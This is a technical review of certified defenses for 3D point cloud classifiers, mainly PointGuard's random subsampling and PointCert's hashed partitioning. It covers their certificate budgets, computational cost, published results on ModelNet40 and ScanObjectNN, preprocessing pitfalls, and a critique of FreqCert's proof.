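Every doubling of the sub-cloud roughly halves the limit on the budget, but the gain in accuracy shrinks. Going from 16 to 32 points adds 11 percentage points, while going from 128 to 256 adds 0.4. Beyond about 128 points, doubling adds almost no accuracy, at least with this network. Voting probably makes accuracy depend even less on sub-cloud size, because it helps most where predictions from single sub-clouds are unreliable.

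Real votes are rarely unanimous, so the best sub-cloud size also depends on the gap between the top two classes' votes. For a cloud whose votes match the averages in the table, with all the wrong votes going to one rival, random subsampling certifies about 107 modifications with 16 points per sub-cloud, 98 with 32 and 59 with 64. The partition certifies about 49, 42 and 25 at the same sizes. With eight points, fewer than half the votes are correct and the rival could win. The budget changes only slightly between 16 and 32 points, the range that contains both papers' defaults. These figures are for one average cloud. Easily confused objects need larger sub-clouds, and distinctive objects could manage with smaller ones.

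Under random subsampling, a denser scan raises the budget in proportion but has little effect on clean accuracy, since 16 random points from a dense scan look much like 16 from a sparse one. In a partition with a fixed m, a sparser scan leaves fewer points in each part. If a sensor delivered 2,048 points instead of 10,000, 400 parts would hold about five points each, and Dovrat and colleagues reported accuracy of 26.9% with four points and 45.8% with eight. A defender could vary m with the number of points in the scan, but an attacker could then reshuffle every part by adding one point. It is safer to fix m for the sparsest scans and accept a smaller budget on the others.

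### Passes and points

By default, PointGuard runs the base classifier 10,000 times per cloud, regardless of the cloud's size. PointCert runs it once for each non-empty part, 400 by default, and processes every point exactly once. The table compares them on 10,000-point clouds at both papers' default sizes and at k = 256, which Zhang and colleagues used for PointGuard in their main comparison.

| Points per sub-cloud | Random subsampling: passes | Random subsampling: points | Hashed partition: passes | Hashed partition: points |
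|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 2,560,000 | 39 | 10,000 |

PointNet's arithmetic depends more on the number of points than on the number of passes, because the network handles each point separately before pooling. The layers after pooling run once per pass and, with the layer sizes in Qi and colleagues' simplest version, take about as many multiplications as processing four or five points. A partition into 400 parts therefore needs about 18% more arithmetic than a single pass over the undivided cloud. At k = 25, random subsampling needs about 25 times as much arithmetic as the partition, and at k = 256 it needs about 220 times as much.

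The ratio of classifier passes between the two methods changes with the density of the scan. To keep 25 points per part in a cloud of 100,000 points, a partition needs 4,000 passes, while random subsampling still needs 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert takes less than 0.51 seconds per cloud, which they attribute to the small size of the parts. Neither paper gives a running time for PointGuard. Multiplying 0.51 seconds by the ratio of passes gives at most about 13 seconds for PointGuard, but this is a weak estimate. The simplest PointNet needs about 1.5 billion multiplications to process ten thousand points, which a modern graphics processor finishes in milliseconds, so most of the half-second is probably overhead, such as hashing the points and starting hundreds of small passes. Random subsampling would have an advantage here because its sub-clouds are equal in size, which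 makes them easy to stack and process together. A careful implementation of either method could be much faster.

At 0.51 seconds per cloud, one machine classifies about two clouds a second. A vehicle that classifies ten objects a second would need about five machines or a faster program, so even the faster defense may not be ready for continuous use.

### Predicting and certifying

Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes both the label and the budget from the same 10,000 votes. A defender who wants only a label needs far fewer, because most of the votes serve to narrow the confidence bounds. If the top two labels have true shares of 70% and 20%, a test that compares them at an error probability of 0.0001 would identify the winner from 100 votes in more than nine runs out of ten. At k = 16 points per vote, that is 1,600 points, fewer than in one ordinary pass over a 2,048-point cloud.

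The label from 100 draws is still very likely to match the ideal classifier's label, so it has the same protection against attack, but the defender has no figure for how far that protection extends. A system could label every cloud with 100 draws and run the remaining draws only where it needs that figure, for instance before an irreversible action. It could also certify with fewer draws. Cutting N to 1,000 removes nine tenths of the passes but lowers the modification budget from 33 to about 25 on a 70-to-20 vote over 2,048 points.

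PointCert's computational advantage at the default settings therefore comes largely from the number of draws random subsampling uses. With 400 draws of 25 points each, random subsampling does the same amount of work as PointCert on a 10,000-point cloud and still certifies more modifications on a 70-to-20 vote.

With a partition, the certificate needs no extra classifier passes, since the budget follows from the vote counts by a subtraction and a division. Computing only the prediction saves less than it does with random subsampling. The defender can stop once the leader's margin exceeds the number of parts still to be labelled, because the remaining votes can't then change the result. If the leader gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, and the parts are labelled in random order, this happens after about 267 of the 400 passes.

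## Certified accuracy measured on ModelNet40, ScanNet and ScanObjectNN

The published certified accuracies for PointGuard and PointCert come from the papers that introduced the two methods, both of which Liu, Jia and Gong co-wrote. The best-known numbers are 69.7% at 30 modified points for PointGuard and 79% at 50 perturbed points for PointCert. PointGuard was tested on clouds of 2,048 points and PointCert on clouds of 10,000, so the attacker changes 1.5% of the cloud in the first test and 0.5% in the second. The PointCert paper also reports a certified accuracy of zero for PointGuard at 50 points, but this follows from the sub-cloud size chosen for PointGuard.

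### PointGuard on clouds of 2,048 points

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the base classifier, and on ScanNet with DGCNN. They extracted 6,263 training clouds and 2,061 test clouds in 16 categories from ScanNet's 1,513 indoor scenes. They used their default settings of k = 16 points per sub-cloud and N = 10,000 draws on both datasets.

With 30 modified points per ModelNet40 cloud, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7%. Gaussian smoothing scored 0%, as did plain PointNet under a gradient-based attack. Liu and colleagues take the matching zeros as a sign that the modification attack is strong. PointNet's score is enough to show this, and smoothing would have scored 0% at this noise level whatever the attack.

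Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard was slightly less accurate than the undefended network when there was no attack. They plot the ScanNet results as curves and give numerical certified accuracies only for ModelNet40.

For deletion, PointGuard is compared with DUP-Net, a defense that discards outlying points before classifying the cloud. The DUP-Net figures come from its own paper and show its accuracy under one deletion attack.

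| Deleted points | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, empirical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's guarantee comes with little loss of accuracy here. Its certified accuracy against every possible deletion is almost as high as DUP-Net's accuracy against one attack. DUP-Net's figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower, whereas PointGuard's are guaranteed lower bounds, so the table doesn't establish which defense is more robust.

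### The vote gaps behind these accuracies

PointGuard's theorem sets a minimum vote gap for each attack, so every published figure is the share of point clouds that are labeled correctly and have a gap above a known value. The table's last two columns give the number of modified points that the same gap would certify.

| Published result | Share of clouds | Gap above | Modified points out of 2,048 | Modified points out of 10,000 |
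|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deleted | 73.4% | 0.33 | 22 | 111 |
| 30 modified | 69.7% | 0.42 | 30 | 146 |
| 100 deleted | 64.3% | 0.55 | 40 | 199 |
| 150 deleted | 53.5% | 0.71 | 54 | 267 |

The four results are consistent with one another, since the share of clouds falls steadily as the gap rises. They also imply that certified accuracy on 2,048-point clouds should be about 64% at 40 modified points and 53% at 54. It must reach zero by 87, where even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a prediction.

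The last column is a projection. It assumes that the base classifier votes the same way on 16 random points from a dense scan as on 16 from a sparse one, an assumption neither paper tests.

### PointCert on clouds of 10,000 points

Zhang and colleagues kept all 10,000 points of each ModelNet40 cloud because they considered this closer to a real attack. With the default 400 parts and a base classifier trained on half of the training clouds, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker can perturb at most 50 points, while PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing both scored 0%.

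This is the only certified accuracy that the paper states as a number, and the attack it refers to has to be inferred. Zhang and colleagues plot separate curves for added, deleted, modified and perturbed points. The word "perturb" suggests the last of these, for which PointCert's certified accuracy is the same as for modification. This reading also fits smoothing, which has a certificate only for modification. Deletion is very unlikely because PointGuard's certified accuracy is zero. At the sub-cloud size they used for PointGuard, a gap of 0.73 is enough to certify 50 deletions, and some clouds surely had a gap that large.

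The 79% therefore most likely refers to modification and mixed attacks. A vote over 400 parts needs a lead of at least 200 to withstand 50 modifications, so on this reading at least 79% of the test clouds were classified correctly with a gap of 0.5 or more. If the figure refers to addition attacks instead, the gap only has to be 0.25.

The second dataset, ScanObjectNN, contains scans of real objects in 15 categories, with 2,319 clouds for training and 583 for testing. Zhang and colleagues used two versions, one with the background around each object (averaging 9,774 points per cloud) and one without it (averaging 9,594). Their published ScanObjectNN curves compare PointCert's three training arrangements, different numbers of parts and different shares of labelled clouds. The curves don't include PointGuard, so the published comparison between the two methods uses only ModelNet40.

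Zhang and colleagues add that PointCert still outperforms earlier defenses when all clouds are thinned to the smaller sizes used in previous work. They give no figures and don't say how many parts they used. With 2,048 points per cloud, 400 parts would hold only about five points each, so the result is hard to interpret without the number of parts.

### Why PointGuard scored zero

Sub-cloud size trades clean accuracy against robustness, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the competing methods until all had similar accuracy without an attack. They kept m = 400 for PointCert and searched for matching settings for the other methods, which gave a noise level of σ = 0.25 for smoothing and k = 256 for PointGuard. They took the other PointGuard settings from the original paper. Liu and colleagues had earlier matched smoothing to PointGuard in the same way.

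At k = 256, however, PointGuard's theorem can certify at most 26 modified or 26 added points in a cloud of 10,000, even if every sub-cloud gets the same label. Its certified accuracy at 50 points is therefore zero with any classifier. The table gives the smallest vote gap that certifies 50 changed points out of 10,000 at each sub-cloud size.

| Sub-clouds | 50 modified | 50 added | 50 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
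| Random, k = 16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Random, k = 25 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Random, k = 32 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Random, k = 64 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Random, k = 128 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Random, k = 256 | impossible | impossible | 0.73 |
| Hashed, m = 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A hashed partition with 256-point parts would do even worse, certifying at most nine modifications. The zero results from the large sub-clouds, not from random sampling itself.

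Matching the methods on clean accuracy is reasonable, because a defender who can accept only a certain loss on ordinary clouds wants to know which method gives the most protection at that loss. But the result depends on which sub-cloud size the search picks. In Dovrat and colleagues' tests, going from 128 to 256 points raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and that change would halve PointGuard's largest possible budget. A fairer comparison would show each method's clean and certified accuracy over its whole range of sizes.

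At PointGuard's default setting of k = 16, certifying 50 modified points out of 10,000 requires a gap of 0.15. In the 2021 results, 73.4% of Liu and colleagues' test clouds had more than twice that gap. If those votes carry over to the denser clouds, PointGuard would have certified at least 73.4% of them at 50 modified points, where the published comparison shows zero. PointCert would still be ahead, with 79%. At 111 modified points, PointGuard would still certify about 73%, while PointCert with 400 parts cannot certify any cloud beyond 100 modified points.

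A difference in training data weakens this projection. Liu and colleagues trained on all 9,843 training clouds and Zhang and colleagues on half of them, so PointGuard's vote margins would probably have been somewhat narrower in the later comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also applied an image defense based on randomized ablation to the points of a cloud. Its certified accuracy against modification was about the same as PointGuard's and lower than PointCert's. They attribute this to the random selection that ablation and PointGuard share. But ablation and random subsampling have the same condition for certifying modifications, so their similar results are not separate evidence for partitioning.

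### The test with smaller random sub-clouds

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare PointCert with PointGuard at other values of k (32, 64, 128 and 256), with up to 200 added points. They train and test the base classifier at the same size each time. When k is very small, they report, PointGuard tolerates more changed points than PointCert, but its certified accuracy without an attack is much lower. They did not test PointGuard's default of k = 16.

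The theorems predict the greater tolerance, but the low clean accuracy is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to Monte Carlo estimation of the vote shares, but with 10,000 draws, estimation lowers clean accuracy only when the vote is close. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which used even smaller sub-clouds, nearly three quarters of the clouds were classified correctly with a guaranteed lead of more than 3,200 votes. Estimation therefore cannot have lowered accuracy much unless the votes were far closer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

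PointCert's result makes PointGuard's low accuracy more puzzling. As inputs to the base classifier, PointCert's parts should resemble random subsets of about 25 points. If 79% of clouds have a gap of at least 0.5 over the 400 parts, about as many should have one over random subsets of the same size, given the same classifier. With 10,000 random subsets, a defender could then guarantee a gap of about 0.46, enough to certify a prediction against roughly 100 modified points. PointGuard at k = 25 should therefore have a certified accuracy of nearly 79% at 100 modified points, and at least that without an attack. Subsets of 32 points are easier to classify, so its clean accuracy at k = 32 should be no lower.

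If the 79% were a result for addition, the puzzle would be smaller but would remain. With a gap of 0.25, voting over random 25-point subsets would still certify about 75 added points, compared with PointCert's 50.

Differences in training could explain the discrepancy. PointGuard trains on one subset of each cloud per pass and PointCert on all 400 parts, so over the same number of passes, PointGuard's base classifier was trained on 1/400 as many examples. However, Liu and colleagues obtained good results with the same training method and smaller subsets, although they had twice as many clouds.

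The number of draws is another possible explanation. With 400 draws instead of 10,000, the vote would abstain whenever the lead was below about 23% of the votes, which could leave many clouds uncertified. Using 400 draws would contradict the paper's statement that it used PointGuard's original settings, however. The program might also have prepared random subsets and hashed parts differently before passing them to the network.

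The discrepancy may also be small. "Much lower" describes a curve, and the paper doesn't give either method's clean accuracy as a number. If PointCert labelled 88% of clean clouds correctly and PointGuard 76%, both papers' results could be correct, and only a modest difference in votes would need explaining.

There is too little evidence to prefer any of these explanations. An implementation error in PointGuard is perhaps less likely than in most comparisons, since three of PointCert's four authors had developed PointGuard. The question is easy to test because Zhang and colleagues have made their code public. Someone could run PointCert's trained base classifier on random 25-point subsets of the test clouds and count the votes. This would need no new training and would show directly whether hashed parts and random subsets receive the same labels.

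### Attacks adapted to the votes

Certificates apply to every attack, but Zhang and colleagues also measured empirical accuracy with up to 600 points added, modified or perturbed and up to 7,000 deleted. Adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 substantially reduced the undefended network's accuracy.

No published attack targeted the voting defenses, so Zhang and colleagues adapted existing ones:

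- The addition attack adds points one at a time. For each, it uses gradient steps to find the position that most increases the base classifier's average loss when the point joins the sub-clouds. The position can be anywhere in space.
- The deletion attack looks for critical points in every sub-cloud, counts how often each point turns out to be critical and deletes the points with the highest counts.
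- The modification attack deletes t points by the second method and then adds t by the first. The same procedure serves as the perturbation attack.

PointCert had higher empirical accuracy than PointGuard and smoothing under all of these attacks except deletion. This is weak evidence of greater robustness, because the attacks suit random sub-clouds better than hashed parts. In a partition, each point belongs to one part, so its count in the deletion attack is either zero or one. Ranking points by this count cannot distinguish an important point from any other that was critical in its own part. Under random subsampling with k = 256 and 10,000 draws, a point appears in about 256 sub-clouds, so the counts can better distinguish points by importance.

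The addition attack is also inefficient against a partition. It searches for positions that mislead the classifier on average over the parts, but the hash sends each new point to only one part, and the attack as described doesn't control which. If 200 points land in 400 parts at random, they reach only about 157 different parts, because some parts receive several. An attacker who exploits the hash function could send each point to a different part and choose its position to mislead the classifier on that part's 25 points. This would probably lower PointCert's empirical accuracy, which cannot fall below the certified accuracy.

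PointGuard did better than PointCert only against deletion. After an attacker deletes 7,000 points, each of PointCert's parts holds seven or eight points on average, but its base classifier was trained on parts of about 25. PointGuard still draws k points for every sub-cloud, so its base classifier keeps receiving inputs of the size it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation, and it agrees with the theorems, in which random subsampling has its largest advantage against deletion. With k = 16, a unanimous vote over 10,000 draws would certify about 3,100 deletions from a cloud of 10,000 points, while a partition into 400 parts can certify at most 200.

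Every method, including the undefended network, was much more accurate under deletion attacks than under the other attacks with the same number of points. Zhang and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, conclude that existing deletion attacks are weak. The uninformative counts support this conclusion, at least for PointCert.

### Results since 2023

No independent group appears to have published a replication of either paper's certified accuracies. Researchers have continued to work on robust point cloud classifiers, but mostly on defenses without a proof. *PWAVEP* (2026), for example, tries to repair an attacked cloud before classification. It uses wavelets, which separate broad shape from fine detail, to find suspicious points, then removes the riskiest and smooths those at moderate risk. Accuracy measured under the attacks tested is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible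 attack. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) criticises the field for testing defenses against only a few early attacks, which makes the results hard to compare.

Later papers often mention PointGuard without comparing its certified accuracy with that of their own methods. *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024) lists it among defenses that rely on random sampling. In *CloudFort*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that PointGuard often loses an unacceptable amount of accuracy on normal clouds in real applications, while Liu and colleagues call the loss slight. By their figures, PointGuard's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 is at least 73.4%, against about 90% for an undefended network, so the loss could be as large as 16 percentage points.

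*CloudFort* also uses sub-clouds, but it defends against backdoors, where an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a small cluster of points later triggers a chosen label. Its basic scheme divides space into eight regions and forms eight sub-clouds, each with one region left out, so one of them should be free of the trigger. This scheme could not support a certificate like PointCert's, because each point appears in seven of the eight sub-clouds and a single added point could change most of the votes.

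*Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) adapts large pre-trained networks to clouds with noise, missing points or stray points, and measures robustness to this accidental damage instead of attacks. It cites PointGuard for certified robustness but offers no certificate. Its best network labels 93.3% of clean ModelNet40 clouds correctly. A network like this, retrained on sub-clouds, could replace PointNet in either voting method. The gain is uncertain, since switching from PointNet to DGCNN made almost no difference to PointCert.

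*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, the closest work to a successor, reports certified accuracy on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. Its certificate covers only small shifts of a fixed number of points, so a high score cannot be converted into a number of points that an attacker may add, delete or place anywhere.

The figures from 2021 and 2023 therefore seem to remain the best published certificates against these attacks. Which is better depends on whether one measures an attack by the number of points or by their share of the cloud. PointCert certifies higher accuracy at a larger number of points, reaching 79% at 50 points. But PointGuard certifies 69.7% of clouds when the attacker modifies 1.5% of the points, while PointCert's default partition cannot certify any cloud beyond 1%.

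## Preprocessing, and attacks that move every point slightly

In both theorems, the perturbation size is the number of changed points in the cloud that enters the splitting step. An attacker usually acts earlier, on the scene or the raw scan. If preprocessing then changes points the attacker never touched, those points count too. Several ordinary preprocessing steps change many such points. The failures described here follow from the definitions and the two theorems, not from published experiments.

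### One added point that changes every coordinate

Point cloud networks usually receive objects in a standard position and size. Preprocessing typically subtracts the centroid (the average of all points) from every point, then divides by the largest distance from the centre, so the cloud fits inside a sphere of radius 1. The table shows the effect on a cloud of four points when an attacker adds a fifth at (0, 0, 10). The centroid moves from the origin to (0, 0, 2), and the largest distance from it grows from 1 to 8.

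| Raw point | Normalised without the attack | Normalised after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.125, 0, −0.25) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−0.125, 0, −0.25) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.125, −0.25) |
| (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −0.125, −0.25) |
| (0, 0, 10), added | | (0, 0, 1) |

The perturbation size is 5 − 4 = 1 for the raw clouds, which share four points, and 5 for the normalised clouds, which share none. In a cloud of 10,000 points with radius 1, adding one point at distance 10 makes normalisation shrink the object to a tenth of its size, which gives a perturbation size of 10,001. The hash then sends almost every point to a different part.

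Even an added point only 0.5 from the centre of the same cloud changes the strings that go into the hash, because it moves the centroid by 0.00005. The new parts are still random samples of the same shape, so the vote will probably come out much as before, although no theorem guarantees it. With the distant point, the base classifier receives objects a tenth of the usual size, and the label may well change.

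Random subsampling also loses its guarantee, because no sub-cloud of the attacked cloud is identical to an original one. The guarantee holds again if the base classifier normalises each sub-cloud a second time. The second normalisation cancels the first, so a sub-cloud without the added point is the same as before, apart from rounding errors. Normalising again doesn't help a hashed partition, because the points have already gone to different parts.

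Neither defense paper describes when it normalises the clouds. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both take ModelNet40 points to lie in a cube of side 2, which suggests that the clouds were scaled before any simulated attack. If so, the published certified accuracies are valid for attacks on scaled clouds, but a deployed system scales each cloud after the attacker has acted. Zhang and colleagues' addition attack puts no limit on a new point's coordinates, so scaling after that attack would let one distant point move all the others and invalidate the certificate. Anyone who adapts Zhang and colleagues' public code to live scans should first check when the code scales the clouds.

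### Downsampling and outlier removal

Many systems thin a dense scan with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. Suppose a cloud has points on a line at 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10, and the program keeps three, starting from 0. It picks 10, then 5. If an attacker adds a point at 14, the program picks 14, then 8. The two samples share only the point at 0, so one added point counts as two changes. In a sample of 1,024 points, each altered choice can alter later ones.

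A very distant point does less harm here. If the attacker adds a point at 30, the program picks 30 and then 10. The new point takes up one place in the sample, and the program picks the other points in the same order as before.

Outlier filters can fail more badly. A common kind computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and removes points whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Suppose these distances in a cloud of 1,000 points are roughly normal, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The cut-off is 0.06, and the filter removes about 160 points. If an attacker adds one point whose average distance is 10, the mean rises to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 0.31, so the cut-off becomes 0.37. The filter removes the new point but keeps the 160 it used to remove, so the perturbation size after filtering is about 160.

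### Split first, then normalise

The safe order is to split the raw cloud and then normalise, filter or thin each sub-cloud separately. Each of these steps then depends only on the points in one sub-cloud, so it counts as part of the base classifier, as the completion network does, and the theorems still apply. A distant added point can still change the votes of the sub-clouds that contain it, but the certificate already counts those votes as lost.

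Preprocessing steps before the split are safe if they treat each point separately, such as converting units, dividing by a fixed constant or cropping to a fixed region. If changing one point in the raw scan changes at most L points in the processed cloud, a budget of r changes to the processed cloud covers r/L changes to the raw scan, rounded down. L is 1 for fixed scaling and the size of the whole cloud for centring.

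Normalising small sub-clouds lowers accuracy, because 25 points give only a rough estimate of an object's centre. The estimate's standard error along each axis is a fifth of the points' standard deviation along that axis. Training the base classifier on sub-clouds normalised in the same way should recover much of the lost accuracy, but neither paper measures this.

### Number formats and duplicate points

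Zhang and colleagues don't specify a format for the coordinate strings, and a program could mix two formats by accident. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 prints as 0.1, but after conversion to 64 bits it prints as 0.10000000149011612. A certificate computed in one precision therefore doesn't apply to a program that hashes in the other. Zero can also print as "0.0" or "-0.0", and a program should convert both to the same string.

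Duplicates matter because both papers define a cloud as a set, while scan files are lists. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 copies of one existing point to a file of 10,000. The set hasn't changed, so the perturbation size is zero. But about 91% of random 25-entry sub-clouds drawn from the list will contain at least one of the added copies. The defender can remove exact duplicates before sampling, or count every copy as a separate point, in which case this attack has size 1,000. Hashed partitioning doesn't have this problem, since identical points always go into the same part.

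### Why tiny shifts are outside both guarantees

Shifting all 10,000 points of a cloud counts as 10,000 modifications, however small the shifts, and the default partition can certify against at most 100. Random subsampling can't certify against this attack at any sub-cloud size, because every sub-cloud contains a moved point. Two scans of the same object differ in this way even without an attacker, so a certificate for one scan doesn't apply to the other.

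Rounding the coordinates before the split would cover some tiny shifts, since a point that rounds to the same value hasn't changed, but the gain is very small. With two decimal places and evenly spread coordinates, a budget of 49 points covers shifts of up to about 0.000008 per point. With larger shifts, an attacker could push more than 49 points across a rounding boundary.

### FreqCert and its subsets

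FreqCert, the method introduced in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, is meant for these attacks. It measures an attack by its total displacement, the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. It works as follows:

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer pairs, and compute the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every point. These numbers vary slowly over the object at low frequencies and quickly at high ones. FreqCert keeps the 128 lowest frequencies.
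2. Find each point's dominant frequency, the one at which the square of its number is largest.
3. Divide the frequencies into 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random without replacement, favouring points whose dominant frequency is close to the centre of the band.
4. Label the 32 subsets with the base classifier and return the most common label.

The subsets overlap. With 1,024 points in the cloud, each point appears in four of them on average.

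The certified radius depends on how easily a shift can move points to another band. A point's margin is the distance from its dominant frequency to the centre of the nearest other band. (The printed formula doesn't exclude the point's own band, so a point at the centre of its band would have a margin of zero.) The theorem allows 15 of the 32 subsets to change. If one point can affect at most κ subsets, then p = ⌊15/κ⌋ points may change their dominant frequency. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squares of the p + 1 smallest margins, multiplied by √128/8 and by the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues at the cut-off.

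On ModelNet40, FreqCert's reported certified accuracy stayed above zero up to a total displacement of 0.12, while Gaussian smoothing certified no cloud beyond 0.02. If all 1,024 points move equally, 0.12 allows each to move by about 0.004. Subset size involves the same trade-off as in the other voting methods. With 256 points per subset, certified accuracy was highest for small displacements but reached zero at about 0.08, compared with about 0.14 for 32 points.

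### What the proof leaves out

The proofs in the extended version of *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* do not establish their conclusion that the prediction is stable under a small shift. They rely on the claim that the shift leaves the points' dominant frequencies unchanged, so each subset keeps its members. But the members have moved, so the base classifier receives a different input for every subset, and the proofs do not rule out a change in its label.

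Shifting the whole cloud by a tiny distance gives a counterexample. The shift preserves all distances between points, so the graph and the frequencies stay the same. But a base classifier that returns "chair" when the average x-coordinate is below some threshold, and "desk" otherwise, could change its label on all 32 subsets. Random subsampling and hashed partitioning avoid this problem because an untouched sub-cloud is identical to the original. FreqCert would need a further guarantee, such as a proof that the shift doesn't change the base classifier's label on any subset.

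The random draw in step 3 is also a problem, because the theorems include no error probability, yet two runs on the same cloud can select different subsets and return different labels. Even if no point changes its dominant frequency, a new draw for the attacked cloud may not select the original subsets again. Reusing the same random numbers would fix this only if all the sampling weights stayed the same. When one point's dominant frequency changes, its weights change in every band, and so do the other points' sampling probabilities. With an ordinary sampling routine, this could alter more than κ subsets.

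The calculation of the radius also contains errors. Allowing 15 changed subsets is correct only if the original vote was unanimous. If it was 20 to 12, five changed votes can reverse the result. The proof also keeps the eigenvectors fixed, although moving the points changes the graph they are computed from. Finally, a factor of √K, where K = 128 is the number of frequencies, moves from the denominator to the numerator between two steps. Correcting this makes the radius 64 times smaller. If the experiments used the printed constant, a radius of 0.12 would become about 0.002.

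Certified accuracy fell to zero near 0.12 with both PointNet and DGCNN, which is consistent with a formula that ignores the votes, so 0.12 should not be treated as a certificate. FreqCert may still be robust in practice. At a displacement of 1.25, FreqCert with DGCNN labelled 74.8% of clouds correctly under a gradient-based attack, compared with 68.6% for DUP-Net. Both figures come from one attack, so they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

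The result for smoothing is also surprisingly low. At σ = 0.5, the noise level used in the comparison, a cloud whose top two classes get 60% and 30% of the votes has a radius of about 0.19, which is more than 0.12. Smoothing at this noise level roughly matched PointGuard's clean accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests, so most of their clouds probably had radii well above 0.02. FreqCert's main experiments used DGCNN instead of PointNet, and noise may affect DGCNN more because it builds neighbour graphs. Training on noisy clouds could also make a large difference.

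The FreqCert paper argues that small shifts in the points can change the results of sampling or outlier removal, and so invalidate smoothing's guarantee. A defender can avoid this by adding the noise to the raw cloud and then preprocessing each noisy copy. The paper also claims to present the first framework for certifying point cloud classifiers against such continuous shifts, but Liu and colleagues had already applied smoothing's distance guarantee to point clouds in 2021.

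### Bounds computed through the network

Another group of methods proves robustness to small shifts for one particular network, without a vote. A bound-propagation verifier starts with the positions each point could reach by moving at most a given distance, then computes upper and lower bounds on each layer's output in turn. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, no such shift can change the prediction. Lancaster University's *Verifying 3D Point Cloud Machine Learning Models* presents one such tool, 3DVerifier, with its source code. *3DeformRS* (2022) covers rotations and other deformations, which also change almost every coordinate, by applying randomized smoothing to the parameters of the transformation.

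A verifier could in principle supply the missing assumption about the base classifier. Under random subsampling, the defender could run the verifier on every sampled sub-cloud and count a vote for the winner only if the shift provably cannot change the label. All unverified votes would be treated as possible votes for the runner-up. The existing theorem would then cover a small shift of every point together with a few arbitrary changes. This would take up to 10,000 verifier runs per cloud at the default settings. The method would not work for a partition based on MD5, because even a tiny shift sends points to different parts.

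## Fixed seeds, several hash functions and other ways to form the subsets

With sub-clouds of equal size, random subsampling certifies against more changed points than a hashed partition, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this chance of error while keeping the overlapping sub-clouds. They fixed the seed of PointGuard's random number generator so that every run on a given cloud draws the same sub-clouds.

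### PointGuard with a frozen seed

With a fixed seed, the vote counts are exact, and the proof used for PointCert gives a tight, deterministic certificate. But its certified accuracy was low. The result is plotted as a curve for up to 200 added points, with no numbers in the text. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single added point can influence every sub-cloud in the worst case. The attacker may then control the whole vote, so the budget for addition is zero even when the vote is unanimous.

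The added point can influence a sub-cloud without being in it. A program with a fixed seed picks positions in a list, so it has the same weakness as a split by file order. Suppose the list contains the points a to f in sorted order, and the attacker adds a point z that comes first.

| Places drawn | Sub-cloud before | Sub-cloud after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | a, d | z, c |
| 2 and 6 | b, f | a, e |
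| 3 and 5 | c, e | b, d |

Only one sub-cloud contains z, but all three have changed. In practice, the generator may also draw different positions when the list has seven entries instead of six.

Fresh randomness avoids this because PointGuard's theorem compares all possible subsets of the two clouds, most of which are the same in both. The attacker also has to choose the new point before the defender draws the sub-clouds. If the defender draws 10,000 sub-clouds of 25 points from a cloud of 10,000, about 25 of them will contain the new point, and the chance that more than 50 do is about three in a million. With a coordinate hash, adding the new point doesn't move any other point to a different subset.

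A defender could also use a separate hash for each sub-cloud to decide which points belong to it. The sub-clouds would overlap, and an added point would not displace other points. But a useful certificate needs a limit on how many sub-clouds one point can join, and that limit must hold for every position. This scheme has no such limit, so an attacker could search for positions that put a point in unusually many sub-clouds.

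### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues designed hash bagging to defend against poisoned training data. It uses several hash functions, each of which splits the training set into disjoint subsets. A separate classifier trains on each subset, and all of them vote. Subsets from different hash functions overlap, but each training example belongs to at most one subset per function, which limits how many classifiers it can affect.

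The defender chooses the subset size and the number of classifiers independently. For example, to train three classifiers on three examples each from a training set of six, the defender uses both subsets from the first hash function and one of the two from the second.

The impact factors within each partition are the same as in PointCert, so with h hash functions the attacker can affect at most h times as many votes as with one. Chen and colleagues also calculate how many test predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. This "collective" certificate has no direct use for point clouds, because changing one scan doesn't affect the label of another. Only the results that certify each prediction separately are relevant.

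The table shows these results for 50 classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. Attack sizes are percentages of the number of classifiers. The middle column uses Jia and colleagues' probabilistic certificate for bagging, with 99.9% confidence.

| Attack size | Random subsets, deterministic | Random subsets, probabilistic | Hashed subsets, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
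| 5% | 72.8% | 68.0% | 87.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 65.6% | 86.4% |
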